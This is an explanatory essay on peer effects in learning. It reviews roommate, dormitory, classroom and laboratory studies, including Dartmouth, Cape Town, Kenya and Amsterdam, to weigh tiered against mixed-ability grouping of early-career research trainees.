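# Peer effects on research skill in early-career scientists, and the choice between tiered and mixed-ability training

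## What a peer effect is and why it is hard to measure

A peer effect is a change in a person's outcome caused by who their peers are or what those peers do. A student may learn more because a roommate is good at statistics, or less because the roommate throws parties. Sociologists were estimating peer effects in the 1960s, and economists have added a large literature since the 1990s. Most of it is about schoolchildren and undergraduates, and far less is about people learning to do research, although they also pick up much of the craft from their cohort, labmates and nearby colleagues.

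Anyone who runs a research training programme has to decide how to group the trainees. Suppose a programme has forty places. Some applicants have already written a paper, and others have taken one relevant course. The director can group people of similar level, spread the strongest across all the groups, or assign people at random and spend the effort on something else. The same choice comes up in doctoral programmes, summer schools and the short fellowships through which people enter fast-moving fields such as AI safety.

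Grouping people of similar measured ability is *tiering*; the education literature calls it tracking, streaming or ability grouping. *Mixing* means forming groups that contain people of different measured ability, by chance or by design. The word "tiered" causes trouble, because people apply it to three separate arrangements:

- **Selective admission** decides who gets one of the forty places at all.
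- **Sorting within a programme** divides the people who already have places into groups by level.
- **Staged progression** runs one programme after another, so that those who finish an introductory course can apply for an advanced one.

Nearly all the experiments test sorting within a programme, so they give no direct evidence on how selective admission should be or whether a beginners' course should lead into an advanced one.

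Even for sorting, comparing tiered and mixed classes seldom isolates the effect of peers. *How Do Peers Impact Learning?*, a laboratory experiment on peer teaching, starts from this problem, since schools that tier usually change the curriculum and the teaching too. If pupils then do better, the cause could be their classmates or lessons pitched at the right level. The difference may not matter to a director, but it matters to a researcher who wants to know whether peers affect learning.

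Groups also differ in *ability mix*, the spread of measured ability among people at the same career stage, as in a class of first-year doctoral students. *Seniority mix* is the spread of experience within a group. It is usually wide in a laboratory, where new doctoral students work beside senior ones and postdocs, who have finished a doctorate and hold temporary research posts. The scientist who leads the laboratory is the principal investigator (PI). A *near-peer* is someone one or a few career stages ahead. Evidence about ability mix can't be applied to seniority mix without further argument, because a third-year student knows things that a gifted beginner does not.

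### What counts as research skill

Research skill includes framing a question that is worth answering and possible to answer, designing a study that could answer it, and analysing the results. Throughout, a researcher has to judge which odd results to pursue, which to distrust, and when to give up on a project. No standard test measures all of these abilities, so studies use proxies.

Grades are the most common measure of learning in studies of peer effects. *Peer Effects and Alcohol Use among College Students* (Kremer and Levy, 2008) uses grade point average as a proxy for learning, but notes that a student's average can also change because the student chose different courses, or spent less time on examinable material and more on other learning. Grades are an even weaker proxy for research skill, because most coursework questions are framed by someone else and have known answers.

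Publications are a closer measure of research skill, but they appear years late and depend on the laboratory's money, equipment and topic. Labmates also often sign the same papers, so a productive labmate can lengthen a student's publication list without teaching the student anything. Completing the degree or programme is a low bar, and some capable people leave for good reasons. The most direct approach is to have raters score doctoral students' writing without knowing who wrote it, but this is expensive and few studies have done it. Most of the evidence on peers therefore concerns outcomes that measure research skill only indirectly.

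### Why people who work together resemble each other

Friends, roommates and labmates tend to have similar results. They would do so to some extent even if nobody influenced anybody.

One reason peers resemble each other is selection. Ambitious students seek each other out and strong laboratories recruit strong applicants, so the people were already alike before they met. Another reason is shared circumstances. Kremer and Levy give examples from student housing, where two roommates may have the same residential adviser, suffer the same noise or take the same section of a popular course. Members of a laboratory share a PI, a budget and a set of instruments, so they all benefit when the laboratory has a good year.

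Another difficulty would remain even if a researcher could remove the effects of selection and circumstances. When two students influence each other, each is a cause of the other's results, and a researcher cannot tell from those results alone which way the influence ran. The economist Charles Manski named this the reflection problem, and his *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1993) is the standard treatment. His lecture *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006) explains the name. Someone who sees a person and a mirror image move together cannot tell from the movements alone whether the image causes the person to move, the person causes the image to move, or something outside moves both. Watching for longer does not help, because the observer needs some knowledge of optics. Likewise, a researcher cannot solve the reflection problem with more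 data of the same kind, and needs some outside knowledge of how the groups formed or how people behave.

Manski also distinguished two kinds of peer influence. The 1991 working-paper version of *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* gives the example of a teenager deciding whether to leave school. If the decision depends on how many schoolmates are dropping out, the effect is *endogenous*, because the teenager is responding to their behaviour. If it depends on the schoolmates' family backgrounds, the effect is *exogenous*, or contextual. Similarly, a doctoral student who works carefully because the labmates work carefully experiences an endogenous effect, while one who benefits because the labmates arrived knowing how to program experiences a contextual effect. When good habits spread from person to person, training one student well also helps the others, a gain that economists call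 a social multiplier. Training one student does not produce this multiplier if only the labmates' prior background matters.

### What random assignment cures and what it leaves

Random assignment, which means placing people in groups by chance, deals with selection. If a lottery picks the roommates, strong students end up with strong roommates only as often as chance would produce. Without a lottery, researchers look for *quasi-random variation*, meaning differences in peers that nobody planned. For instance, one year's doctoral intake may happen to contain more women than the next, and a researcher may treat the difference as if chance had assigned it. The researcher has to defend that assumption in each case.

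Roommates matched by lottery still share the same corridor noise, which can affect both students' results. Kremer and Levy therefore relate a student's results to traits the roommate had before college, such as school grades, instead of to the roommate's results in the same term. Neither the noise nor the student could have affected those earlier grades, so this also deals with the two-way influence in the reflection problem. Kremer and Levy add that researchers need students' housing forms, because housing offices often match students on smoking or sleeping hours before drawing lots. With these forms, researchers can compare only students who had the same chance of getting a given roommate.

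Fairlie, Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Peer Effects among College Students*, point out that earlier measures of ability may miss the ability that matters for the subject being studied. For example, an entrance test might not measure how careful a partner is at the bench. A study using that test could then find no effect of peers' ability because it had measured the wrong ability.

Fairlie and colleagues also describe problems that remain even after a fair lottery assigns people to groups. One is *self-sorting*: people choose whom to work with inside their assigned group, and researchers almost never see those choices. Using the average ability of a class of thirty assumes that each of the other twenty-nine students counts equally, which is implausible. Large random classes also have nearly the same average ability, so researchers must detect the effects of very small differences.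 If ability among individuals has a spread of 1, the averages of randomly drawn sets of twenty-nine classmates have a spread of only about 0.19. Researchers also don't know in advance which feature of a group to measure, which could be the average, the best student, or one or two people who disrupt everybody else. To avoid most of these problems, Fairlie and colleagues had a large American university randomly assign laboratory partners in introductory chemistry, so that each student had one known peer for the whole term.

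In *Peers as treatments*, Krauth (2025) raises a more basic doubt about what any such study has measured. A school cannot change one trait of a classroom and leave the rest alone. To have fewer boys in a class of fixed size, it must replace a particular boy with a particular girl, who will also differ from him in motivation, behaviour and much else. Project STAR, an American class-size experiment, assigned pupils to classrooms at random. Researchers have used its classes to estimate the influence of classmates' sex, age, poverty, motivation and earlier achievement, but each child has all these traits at once. Krauth proposes reading the estimates more modestly, as the effect of exchanging one typical person for another. In a class of sixteen, he calculates, replacing a random girl with a random boy lowered the average mathematics score by 0.035 of a standard deviation (SD). The SD is the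 usual unit for comparing effects across tests; a gain of 0.2 SD moves a median student to about the 58th percentile.

A peer's other traits can matter more than the trait that an organiser sorts by. In Kremer and Levy's study, a roommate's school grades and test scores made no detectable difference to a student's college grades. However, men assigned a roommate who had drunk frequently before college averaged 0.28 grade points lower than men assigned a non-drinking roommate, while women showed no such loss. A director who groups trainees by a test score also unintentionally groups them by any traits that correlate with the score.

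### Correlations that come from arithmetic

Some apparent peer effects result only from how the researcher set up the calculation. *The perils of peer effects* (Angrist, 2014) is the best-known warning about this. People's results correlate strongly with their group's average, and researchers often take this for influence, but the paper shows that the correlation alone is not evidence of it. If a researcher relates each person's mark to the average mark of the group, including that person, the estimated effect is exactly 1, even if the marks are dice rolls. This happens because a group whose average is ten points higher must have members whose marks are, on average, ten points higher.

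The usual fix is the *leave-one-out* average, which covers everyone in the group except the person under study. This avoids the automatic 1, but the result then depends only on how alike group members are compared with people in general. Anything that makes them alike raises it, including selection and a good supervisor.

Random assignment introduces an error of the opposite sign. Suppose four trainees, two with ability 1 and two with ability 3, are paired at random. A trainee of ability 1 has one possible partner of ability 1 and two of ability 3, so the expected partner has ability 2.33. For a trainee of ability 3, the expected partner has ability 1.67. Weaker trainees tend to get stronger partners because nobody can be their own partner. The correlation between partners' abilities is minus one third in a pool of four and shrinks to minus one thirty-ninth in a pool of forty. Fairlie and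 colleagues simulated data in which peers had no influence and found that the ordinary method, relating students' results to their partners' results, produced negative estimates. They followed Angrist's advice to keep a study's subjects distinct from their peers by randomly picking one member of each pair as the subject.

All of this assumes that the lottery took place. When Kremer and Levy were choosing a university to study, they found that housing officers often first said their assignments were random, then later explained that they had matched students by hand or in the order the forms came in.

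Xu and Zhu (2026), in *Peer Effects in Classrooms*, measured how much such mistakes matter using the China Education Panel Survey, a national survey of lower secondary schools that many peer-effect studies use. Those studies generally relied on the principal's report that a school assigned pupils to classes at random. Of 106 schools with the necessary data on seventh-graders, 66 had a principal who reported random assignment. In only 27 of those 66 schools did all the subject teachers agree with the principal.

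They then ran the standard check for randomness, which tests whether pupils' backgrounds correlate with those of their classmates within the same school, as they should not if classes are random. Across the 66 schools, the coefficient for having a parent with a degree was 0.106, which was unlikely to arise by chance. In the 27 schools, it was 0.042 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The loss of significance is partly due to the smaller sample, which nearly doubled the standard error, but the coefficient also fell by more than half. The estimated peer effects were much closer to zero in the 27 schools and were largest in the schools where at least one teacher had not confirmed the principal's account.

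Hidden tiering produces this pattern in a simple way. If a school quietly puts its stronger pupils together, the classmates' average carries information about a pupil's own ability that the pupil's earlier test score missed. The pupil does well later, partly because of that unmeasured ability, and a researcher who relies on the leave-one-out average attributes the success to the classmates. Xu and Zhu conclude that a small departure from randomness can pass the standard check and still distort the estimate badly. Even their strict sample may not be spotless. A newer and more sensitive check on parental education gave a p-value of 0.09 there, against 0.03 for the doubtful schools. (A p-value is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if assignment really were random.)

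An effect remained in the 27 schools, where a rise of ten percentage points in the share of classmates with a degree-educated parent was associated with test scores about 0.04 SD higher. Pupils without a degree-educated parent gained roughly twice as much as pupils with one, and this difference matters more than the average effect when forming groups.

### Who gains from whom

The reason lies in the model that most studies use, the *linear-in-means model*. It assumes that a person's outcome rises by a fixed amount for each unit of their peers' average ability:

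y = a + b·x + c·m + e

Here y is the person's outcome, x is the person's own earlier ability, m is the average earlier ability of the peers, and e stands for everything else. The number a is a constant, b measures what a person's own ability contributes, and c is the peer effect.

The single number c covers both of the influences that Manski distinguished. Carrell, Sacerdote and West (2013), in *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?*, give the algebra. Let d be the pull of peers' current results and k the direct effect of their earlier ability. In large groups,

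c = (k + d·b) / (1 − d)

If b is 0.8, d is 0.2 and k is 0.1, then c is 0.325. It is also 0.325 if peers' current results have no influence (d = 0) and k is 0.325. Influence travels differently in the two cases, but an estimate of c cannot distinguish them. The estimate also combines help and discouragement into a net result. Strong peers may teach a person something but also lower that person's rank in the group, which may be discouraging. The effect of a person's rank within a group, with their own ability held fixed, is called a *rank effect*.

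The net result is often enough to predict what happens when a director regroups people. But if the linear-in-means model is right, regrouping cannot raise the total. Carrell and colleagues explain in a footnote that a good peer who changes groups takes exactly as much from the old group as he or she brings to the new one. Krauth similarly observes that putting more boys in one classroom must leave fewer in the others.

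Suppose each of the four trainees gains the same fixed share, 0.2, of their partner's ability. In tiered pairs, each weak trainee gains 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and each strong one gains 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, for a total of 1.6. In mixed pairs, each weak trainee gains 0.6 and each strong one gains 0.2, so the total is again 1.6. The totals match because every trainee's ability counts once, for one partner, under either arrangement. The same holds for larger groups as long as they are equal in size. The director's choice still determines who gains more, and that may be reason enough to prefer one arrangement.

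Now suppose that weak trainees gain 0.4 of a partner's ability, since they have more to learn, and that strong ones gain only 0.1. In mixed pairs, each weak trainee gains 1.2 and each strong one gains 0.1, for a total of 2.6 across the two pairs. In tiered pairs, each weak trainee gains 0.4 and each strong one gains 0.3, for a total of 1.4. If strong trainees instead benefit more from able partners, and the two shares are swapped, the total is 1.4 for mixed pairs and 2.6 for tiered pairs.

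| Share of partner's ability gained | Total gain, tiered pairs | Total gain, mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for everyone | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 for weak, 0.1 for strong | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 for weak, 0.4 for strong | 2.6 | 1.4 |

In this example, the advantage of mixing over tiering equals four times the difference between the weak trainees' share and the strong trainees' share. It does not depend on the average peer effect, so even conclusive evidence that good peers help would not be enough for a director to decide how to form the groups.

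The dispute over tiering is therefore about who gains from whom. Advocates of mixing hold that weaker people gain a great deal from stronger ones, who lose little. Advocates of tiering think that people learn most among others near their own level. A sceptic can answer both by saying that peer effects are so small for everyone that the director's time would be better spent on supervision. Studies can estimate these effects, but the estimates may not hold once somebody acts on them. When the US Air Force Academy used such estimates to regroup its first-year students in order to help the weakest third, those students earned lower grades than similar students in randomly formed groups.

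## The case for mixing: weaker students gain from stronger ones

People who favour mixing argue that skilled trainees are scarce. In a programme of forty, perhaps eight can already spot the flaw in an experimental design or fix code that won't run. If the director puts all eight in one group, they answer questions that most of them could have answered alone, and trainees in the other groups have no skilled peer to ask. With two in each of four groups of ten, every beginner works near someone who knows more.

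Advocates of mixed groups have reasons to expect weak members to gain more than strong members lose. Someone else can easily supply much of what a beginner lacks, such as which tool to use or which result to distrust. An explanation may take the strong member ten minutes and save the weak one a week. Strong members can also learn from papers and supervisors, so they depend less on the group. A second expert in the same group probably adds less than the first, because the first has already answered the question.

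### Roommates at Dartmouth

*Peer Effects with Random Assignment* (Sacerdote, 2001) was the first of the modern studies that use room lotteries. Dartmouth College, which is very selective, began assigning first-year students to rooms at random in 1993. Each student filled in a slip about smoking, late hours, neatness and music while studying. Housing staff sorted the slips into piles by sex and answers, shuffled each pile by hand and filled the rooms from the piles. Sacerdote retrieved the slips to compare students from the same pile. His sample was 1,589 students, nearly all in rooms of two or three. Their test scores did not predict their roommates' scores, whereas roommates' scores had correlated strongly in earlier entering classes, which the college had not assigned by lottery.

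The effect on grades was small. The average first-year student had a grade point average of 3.20 out of 4. A roommate from the top quarter of the college's academic index, which combines test scores and school class rank, raised a student's average by about 0.05 points compared with a roommate from the middle half. A roommate from the bottom quarter did no measurable harm. Roommates' grades were correlated in the first year but no longer correlated by the final year.

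Roommates had more influence on social life. About half the students eventually joined a fraternity, sorority or similar house, and a student whose first-year roommate joined was 8 percentage points more likely to do so. When both students in a two-person room joined, they chose the same house 27% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance. A student was also about 3 percentage points more likely to join if the share of dormmates who had drunk beer before college was 10 points higher. Roommates had no detectable influence on each other's choice of major.

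Sacerdote also estimated which students gained from which roommates. The table gives first-year grade points relative to those of a middle-half student with a middle-half roommate.

| Student's own academic index | Roommate in bottom quarter | Roommate in middle half | Roommate in top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −0.33 | −0.30 | −0.16 |
| Middle half | +0.04 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Top quarter | +0.15 | +0.16 | +0.24 |

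Students from the bottom quarter did 0.17 points better with a top roommate than with a bottom one. Top students also benefited from top roommates, by about 0.10 points. If a housing office rearranged a room of two top students and a room of two bottom students into two mixed rooms, the bottom students would gain 0.34 points between them and the top students would lose 0.20, a net gain of 0.14. Advocates of mixing would predict a net gain, but one of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42).

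Middle students did not benefit from top roommates, which further complicates the argument for mixing. Sacerdote calculated that separating top students from middle ones would add 0.21 points across two rooms (p = 0.07). The Dartmouth estimates therefore favour pairing top students with the weakest students or with each other, and give no reason to spread them evenly. Sacerdote regards these calculations as only suggestive.

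### From one roommate to thirty squadron mates

A roommate is only one of a student's peers, and Sacerdote considered his estimates a lower bound on total peer influence. The US Air Force Academy allows a broader measurement because it assigns first-year students to squadrons of about thirty and requires them to spend most of their time with their squadron. Economists who studied these squadrons estimated much larger effects on grades than the roommate studies had. The effects shrank in later years but persisted, and their size varied with a student's own ability.

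Part of the reason may be that if thirty people influence a student about equally, replacing one of them changes only a thirtieth of the total influence, while replacing the whole squadron changes all of it. A cadet also has fewer people to turn to outside the squadron, whereas a Dartmouth student with an unhelpful roommate can find help along the corridor or on a sports team. Thirty people can also establish what is normal, such as whether to study on a Friday evening, in a way that a single roommate cannot. A laboratory or residential fellowship is closer to a squadron than to a pair of roommates in hours of contact.

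The squadron estimates need some caution because they extrapolate from small differences in average ability between randomly formed groups. In *Raising College Students' Grades*, Carrell proposed using such estimates to design better squadrons, but the students the plan was meant to help ended up with lower grades.

### Cape Town's change of policy

Dartmouth and the Academy assigned students by lottery, so researchers could only infer what tiering would have done there. The University of Cape Town tried both policies, and Garlick (2016) compared the results in *Academic Peer Effects with Different Group Assignment Policies*. Until 2005 the university assigned first-year students to dormitories largely by their national school-leaving exam scores. From 2006 it assigned them at random, because administrators thought the old policy was unfair and contributed to segregation by income.

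About half of the first-year students lived in dormitories, which held 123 people on average. Most of the others lived with their families. Students from every dormitory attended the same classes with the same lecturers, so tiering changed whom they lived with but not their teaching. Few studies of tiering separate the effects of peers from those of teaching so clearly.

The tiering was not strict, because the university applied loose racial quotas, kept most dormitories single-sex and gave late applicants whatever places came free. Even so, students in the top quarter of examination results had dormmates who averaged 0.93 SD higher than the dormmates of students in the bottom quarter.

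Grades might have changed between the two periods for other reasons, such as a weaker intake, so Garlick used students who lived outside the dormitories as a comparison group. Dormitory students scored 0.17 SD above this group under random assignment, in 2007 and 2008, but only 0.04 SD above it under tiering, in 2004 and 2005. The difference of 0.13 SD is the estimated drop in grades due to tiering. Garlick got the same estimate after adjusting for students' backgrounds and earlier results, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.21. He left out 2006 because second-year students were still living in tiered dormitories that year.

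Weaker students suffered almost all of this loss. Tiering lowered the grades of students with below-median examination results by 0.24 SD and those of above-median students by 0.01 SD. Below-median students lived with dormmates who scored 0.27 SD lower than under random assignment, while above-median students lived with dormmates who scored 0.20 SD higher. If peers affected everyone equally, the stronger half should have gained about 0.18 SD. Students in the top quarter may have gained a little, but that estimate is too imprecise to be sure. Tiering also raised the standard deviation of grades by about 19%.

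For comparison, the gap between men's and women's grades at the university was 0.09 SD, and the gap between Black and white students' grades was 0.46 SD. An average loss of 0.13 SD is noticeable but not dramatic. The 0.24 SD loss among weaker students is more serious, particularly since the university could avoid it at almost no expense by changing how it assigned rooms.

These results rely on the assumption that grades inside and outside the dormitories would otherwise have moved in parallel. Garlick tested it with data from 2001 and 2002. He did not know who had lived in a dormitory in those years, so he used attendance at a school outside Cape Town as a stand-in. Depending on how he allowed for earlier trends, the estimated loss from tiering ranged from 0.09 to 0.18 SD, and some of these estimates were imprecise. Students from outside Cape Town did much better than local students in 2006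 and 2007, but not in 2008, when dormitories were still assigned randomly. Garlick could not explain why, and a steady benefit from mixing should have appeared in all three years.

#### Why the total fell

Random assignment still left some dormitories with stronger students than others, and Garlick used these chance differences for a second test. Students' grades rose by about 0.22 SD for each SD of extra ability among their dormmates. The weakest and strongest dormitories differed by less than one SD, so moving a student from the weakest to the strongest would have raised the student's grades by about 0.18 SD.

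To find out whether weaker students responded more, Garlick added two main terms to the linear-in-means model. Using x for a student's own earlier ability and m for the peers' average, as before, the extra terms are

g·x·m + h·m²

If g is negative, able peers help weaker students more than they help stronger students. If h is negative, each rise in the group's average helps less than the one before. For example, a second expert might add less than the first.

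These two numbers determine whether tiering raises or lowers the average grade. Under perfect tiering, everyone's peers match their own ability, so m equals x, and the averages of x·m and m² both equal the average of x². Under random assignment to large groups, m is the same for everybody, and both averages equal the square of average ability. The difference between those two quantities is the variance of ability. Tiering therefore changes the average grade by

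(g + h) × variance of ability

Garlick's estimate of g was about −0.13 in every version of the model, but its statistical significance was borderline. His estimate of h was 0.31 in one version and −0.16 in another that allowed for fixed differences between dormitories. This makes g + h equal to +0.18 in the first version, which favours tiering, and −0.29 in the second, which favours mixing. The evidence that weaker students gain more from able peers (g) is therefore better than the evidence that a second expert adds less than the first (h).

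Garlick's direct comparison of the two policies does not depend on this model. In that comparison, weaker students lost 0.24 SD under tiering, while the version of the model with a negative h predicted a loss of 0.14 SD. The lowest tiered dormitories were weaker than any dormitory in the random years, so the model had to extrapolate. Students may also have chosen their friends differently once the university had sorted them.

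#### Who influenced whom

A 1 SD rise in the average ability of a student's same-race dormmates was associated with a 0.16 SD rise in the student's grades. For dormmates of other races, the estimate was −0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that living in the same building was not enough to produce an effect, though the difference between the two estimates is uncertain (p = 0.11). The journal version, Garlick (2018), also reports stronger effects between students who were socially close. Weak members of a mixed group may therefore gain little from strong members they rarely talk to.

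Taking the same subjects did not seem to matter. The estimate was 0.10 SD for dormmates in a student's own faculty and 0.19 SD for those in other faculties. If the gains had come from students helping each other with coursework, the estimate should have been larger within faculties. The students Garlick interviewed suggested that peers influenced how they divided their time between study and leisure. They also mentioned practical knowledge, such as how to study, approach lecturers and get things done in the university bureaucracy. New researchers need much the same knowledge, although the Cape Town study did not measure research skill.

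### Peers as teachers

Kimbrough, McGee and Shigeoka designed the experiment in *How Do Peers Impact Learning?* to observe direct help between peers, which studies of dormitories and classrooms almost never record. They recruited 448 students at Simon Fraser University in Canada to solve small Sudoku puzzles in sessions of eight. Everyone watched the same instructional video, then worked alone for ten minutes to measure their initial ability. The researchers then split each session into two groups of four. In half the sessions, the four best solvers formed one group and the four weakest formed the other. In the rest, each group had a balanced mix of abilities.

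Each participant then practised on a single puzzle for ten minutes, alone in some sessions and in a group of four in others. Group members shared the puzzle on their screens and talked through headsets. Finally, everyone worked alone again for fifteen minutes. The experimenters measured learning as the fall in a person's average time per correctly solved puzzle.

Ten minutes of talking improved learning by 0.12 SD on average. People who practised alone became 27.6 seconds faster per puzzle, and talking made people a further 11.6 seconds faster. The weaker half gained 0.24 SD from talking, while the stronger half showed no benefit.

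How much weaker participants gained from talking depended on who was in their group. In mixed groups, talking improved their learning by 0.33 SD. Tiering reduced that gain by 0.28 SD, though the second estimate is imprecise (p < 0.10). When people practised alone, tiering had no significant effect. This suggests that tiering hurt weaker participants mainly by separating them from stronger peers who could teach them, and less by making them feel that they were weak.

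Recordings of the conversations support this reading. Two assistants who did not know the purpose of the experiment counted the remarks in which one person tried to teach another, for example by pointing out that a column already contained a five. Mixed groups averaged 4.8 such remarks, more than tiered groups did. The difference was largest for the strong groups, whose members had little to teach each other. Members of the weak groups still tried to help one another, but their advice evidently helped little.

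The experimenters think their result may explain why low scorers have gained from tiering in some real classrooms, including Kenyan primary schools and tutorial groups in Amsterdam. Tiering may have helped teachers fit their lessons to the class or made pupils more motivated, and those benefits may have outweighed the loss of help from stronger classmates. Neither the laboratory nor the Cape Town dormitories had a live teacher, so neither setting could produce a gain from better-fitted lessons. Mixing should therefore matter most where trainees get much of their instruction from each other.

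The experiment is less informative about whether strong people lose by sharing. The stronger half already solved a puzzle in 71 seconds on average, compared with 168 for the weaker half, and they improved by only nine seconds over the session. They had little left to learn, so no arrangement could have held them back much. They also gave up almost nothing by helping, because they had nothing else to do during the practice period. In some sessions the experimenters paid people according to their final rank in the group, so a good explainer risked losing money to a pupil, but this did not noticeably reduce learning. A trainee with a paper due in a month, however, gives up more valuable time by spending an afternoon on another person's code.

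### Habits or knowledge

Kremer and Levy's results cast doubt on the view that strong students pass on what they know. In the room lottery they studied at a large Midwestern university, having a roommate whose school average was one point higher changed a student's college average by only 0.02 points (standard error 0.09). They also reviewed earlier roommate studies and found no consistent pattern. For example, Han and Tao had reported that women gained, especially those with low entrance scores, while Siegfried and Gleason had found that top students gained from top roommates.

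Even a roommate who had drunk only occasionally before college lowered a man's grade average by 0.26 points, almost as much as a frequent drinker did. Most of the harm was to men with low grades. At the tenth percentile of the grade distribution, men with drinking roommates had averages about half a point lower than men with non-drinking roommates, while near the top the difference was small and uncertain.

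The loss in grades associated with a frequent-drinking roommate lasted beyond the year that two people shared a room. In the cohort that Kremer and Levy could follow for two years, such a roommate lowered men's grades by 0.18 points in the first year and by 0.43 in the second, when only 17% of students still lived with their original roommate. The increase could be chance, but grades should have recovered if noise and disruption were the cause, and there was no sign that they had. Kremer and Levy conclude that roommates had changed what students wanted to do with their time. Sacerdote (2000), the working-paper version of the Dartmouth study, similarly suggests that roommates' behaviour after they arrived mattered more than the information or skills they brought with them.

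Advocates of mixing can accept much of this and argue that good habits may spread as bad ones do. Garlick's students described learning habits from their dormmates. But this argument requires a director to know who has good habits, and the Midwestern results suggest that grades and test scores are a poor guide. A programme that mixes its groups by those measures could still put all its careful workers in the same group.

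The type of contact may also explain why roommates' knowledge seemed to matter so little. Roommates seldom work on the same problem, whereas the Sudoku players shared one puzzle and could see each other's mistakes. Two trainees who share a dataset or a piece of software are more like the players. They have a reason to explain things to each other, and the weaker one can use the explanation immediately.

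If peers affect each other through their habits, there is still a case for mixing people by habit. Kremer and Levy estimated that men who drank frequently lost 0.99 grade points when their roommate also drank frequently, while non-drinkers lost 0.27 points with such a roommate. Suppose two frequent drinkers and two non-drinkers share two rooms. If the drinkers room together, they lose 1.98 points in total and the non-drinkers lose nothing, an average loss of about 0.50 per man. If each drinker lives with a non-drinker, the non-drinkers lose 0.54 points in total and the drinkers lose nothing, an average of about 0.14. Mixing therefore reduces the average loss by 0.36 points, though the figure of 0.99 is rough because it comes from only 75 men. Mixing also puts the whole loss on the non-drinkers, who would have lost nothing if they had roomed together.

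## The case for tiering: people learn best among others at their level

People who favour tiering argue that a single session cannot suit trainees at very different levels. Suppose all forty trainees attend a workshop on data analysis, and ten of them have never fitted a regression. The instructor can explain regression from the start while the other thirty wait, or skip it and leave the ten unable to follow the rest of the day. If the director groups trainees by level, each instructor can start from what the whole group already knows.

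Advocates also expect weaker members to speak up more among their equals. A beginner among beginners will ask what a confidence interval means, but may keep quiet next to someone who has already published a paper. In a mixed group, the strongest members may also answer every question before the others have time to think.

Advocates of tiering can accept that able peers help. They hold that a weak trainee gains more from better-aimed lessons and fuller participation than from the strong peers whom tiering takes away. The linear-in-means model rules out this claim, because if able peers help at all in that model, a weak trainee must do worse when the group's average ability falls. Testing the claim requires groups that differ in both their average ability and how similar their members are.

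### Kenyan first-graders and their teachers

Duflo, Dupas and Kremer (2011), in *Peer Effects, Teacher Incentives, and the Impact of Tracking*, set out a model that includes both help from classmates and the teacher's choice of level. With x for a pupil's own earlier ability, m for the classmates' average and e for everything else, as before, the pupil's result is

y = x + f(m) + g(w)·h(t − x) + e

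The term f(m) is the direct effect of classmates. The teacher affects learning through effort, w, and the level of the lesson, t. The function h is largest when the lesson matches the pupil's level, shrinks as the two move apart, and reaches zero when the gap is too wide for the pupil to learn from the lesson. Tiering lowers m for weak pupils, but it may bring t closer to their level.

A teacher's choice of target level t depends on what the teacher stands to gain. In Kenya the main incentive was a national exam at the end of eighth grade, and many pupils dropped out before taking it. Teachers therefore had most to gain from their best pupils. According to the model, they would aim above the middle of a mixed class, but a lower-tier class has no top pupils to aim at.

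In 2005, 140 primary schools in western Kenya received money to hire an extra first-grade teacher. Of these, 121 split a single class of about 90 pupils into two sections. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 60 of the 121 to split the class by school exam results, with the upper half in one section and the lower half in the other. The other 61 schools assigned pupils to sections at random. Both groups of schools got smaller classes, so class size cannot explain a difference between them.

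After 18 months, pupils in the tiered schools scored 0.14 SD higher than those in the other schools, or 0.18 SD higher after adjustment for earlier scores and other characteristics. The upper half gained 0.19 SD and the lower half 0.16 SD. A year after the programme ended, when nearly all the pupils were back in undivided classes, the adjusted advantage was still 0.18 SD. The lower half's advantage was then 0.14 SD, but it was less certain than before (p = 0.09).

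Pupils near the cut-off provide a sharper test. Two pupils in the middle of the same class could have almost identical scores, yet one became the weakest member of the upper section and the other the strongest member of the lower section. Their new classmates differed in average ability by about 1.6 SD, but Duflo and colleagues found no detectable difference between such pupils at the end. They infer that the lower section's lessons suited these pupils better, which made up for the weaker classmates.

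Able classmates did help in these schools. In the 61 schools that divided pupils at random, one section was usually slightly stronger than the other by chance, and a rise of 1 SD in classmates' average final score raised a pupil's own score by about 0.45 SD. Tiering gave the lower half weaker classmates, which on its own would have lowered their scores. Their scores rose, so something else must have changed, most likely the teaching.

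The results for different kinds of teacher support this explanation. The extra teachers worked on short contracts, and a good record could help them win a permanent civil-service job. The existing teachers already had such jobs and were often absent. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned the two teachers to the two sections.

| Teacher | Gain from tiering, lower half | Gain from tiering, upper half |
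|---|---|---|
| Contract teacher | 0.26 SD | 0.16 SD |
| Civil-service teacher | 0.05 SD | 0.23 SD |

Weak pupils with a civil-service teacher gained almost nothing, although the difference between the two figures for the lower half could be due to chance (p = 0.08). On unannounced visits, enumerators found teachers in class and teaching more often in the tiered schools, especially in the upper sections. Civil-service teachers apparently worked harder only when they had strong pupils. A research programme could easily repeat this pattern if its best instructors ask for the top group. The lower tier would then lose its strong peers without getting better teaching.

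Nobody recorded the level at which the Kenyan teachers taught. Lower-half pupils improved most in basic skills and upper-half pupils in more advanced ones. This would happen if teachers had adjusted their lessons, but any successful programme might have the same result. The pupils were also unusually varied, because Kenya had recently abolished school fees and many of the new pupils had never attended a preschool. A selective fellowship has a much narrower range of levels, so its instructors may gain less from dividing participants into tiers.

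### Tutorial groups in Amsterdam

A university experiment comes closer to research training. In *Ability Peer Effects in University*, Booij, Leuven and Oosterbeek (2015) studied 1,876 first-year economics and business students who entered the University of Amsterdam from 2009 to 2011. The students attended lectures together but spent just over 60% of their teaching hours in tutorial groups of about 40, where they asked questions and worked through exercises with a faculty member or doctoral student. Everyone took the same courses and exams, and the examiners marked all the exams together, so a weak group could not benefit from generous marking.

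Booij and colleagues cite the failed regrouping at the US Air Force Academy as an example of how extrapolating from the small differences among randomly formed groups can go wrong. In Amsterdam, they deliberately made the differences large. They sorted students into three bands by their average in the national school-leaving exams, then varied each band's share across the 48 tutorial groups. Some groups had students from one band, some from two and some from all three. Within each band, they assigned students to groups at random.

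This produced far more varied groups than an ordinary lottery would have. Group averages ranged from about 1 SD below the overall average to 1.6 SD above it, whereas under an ordinary lottery nearly all would have fallen within 0.3 SD of it. The spread of ability within a group ranged from 0.3 to 1.5 SD, compared with 0.8 to 1.2 SD under an ordinary lottery.

The main outcome was the number of course credits a student earned in the first year, out of 60. Booij and colleagues preferred credits to grades because more than half of the students missed at least one exam, and an average grade covers only the exams a student took.

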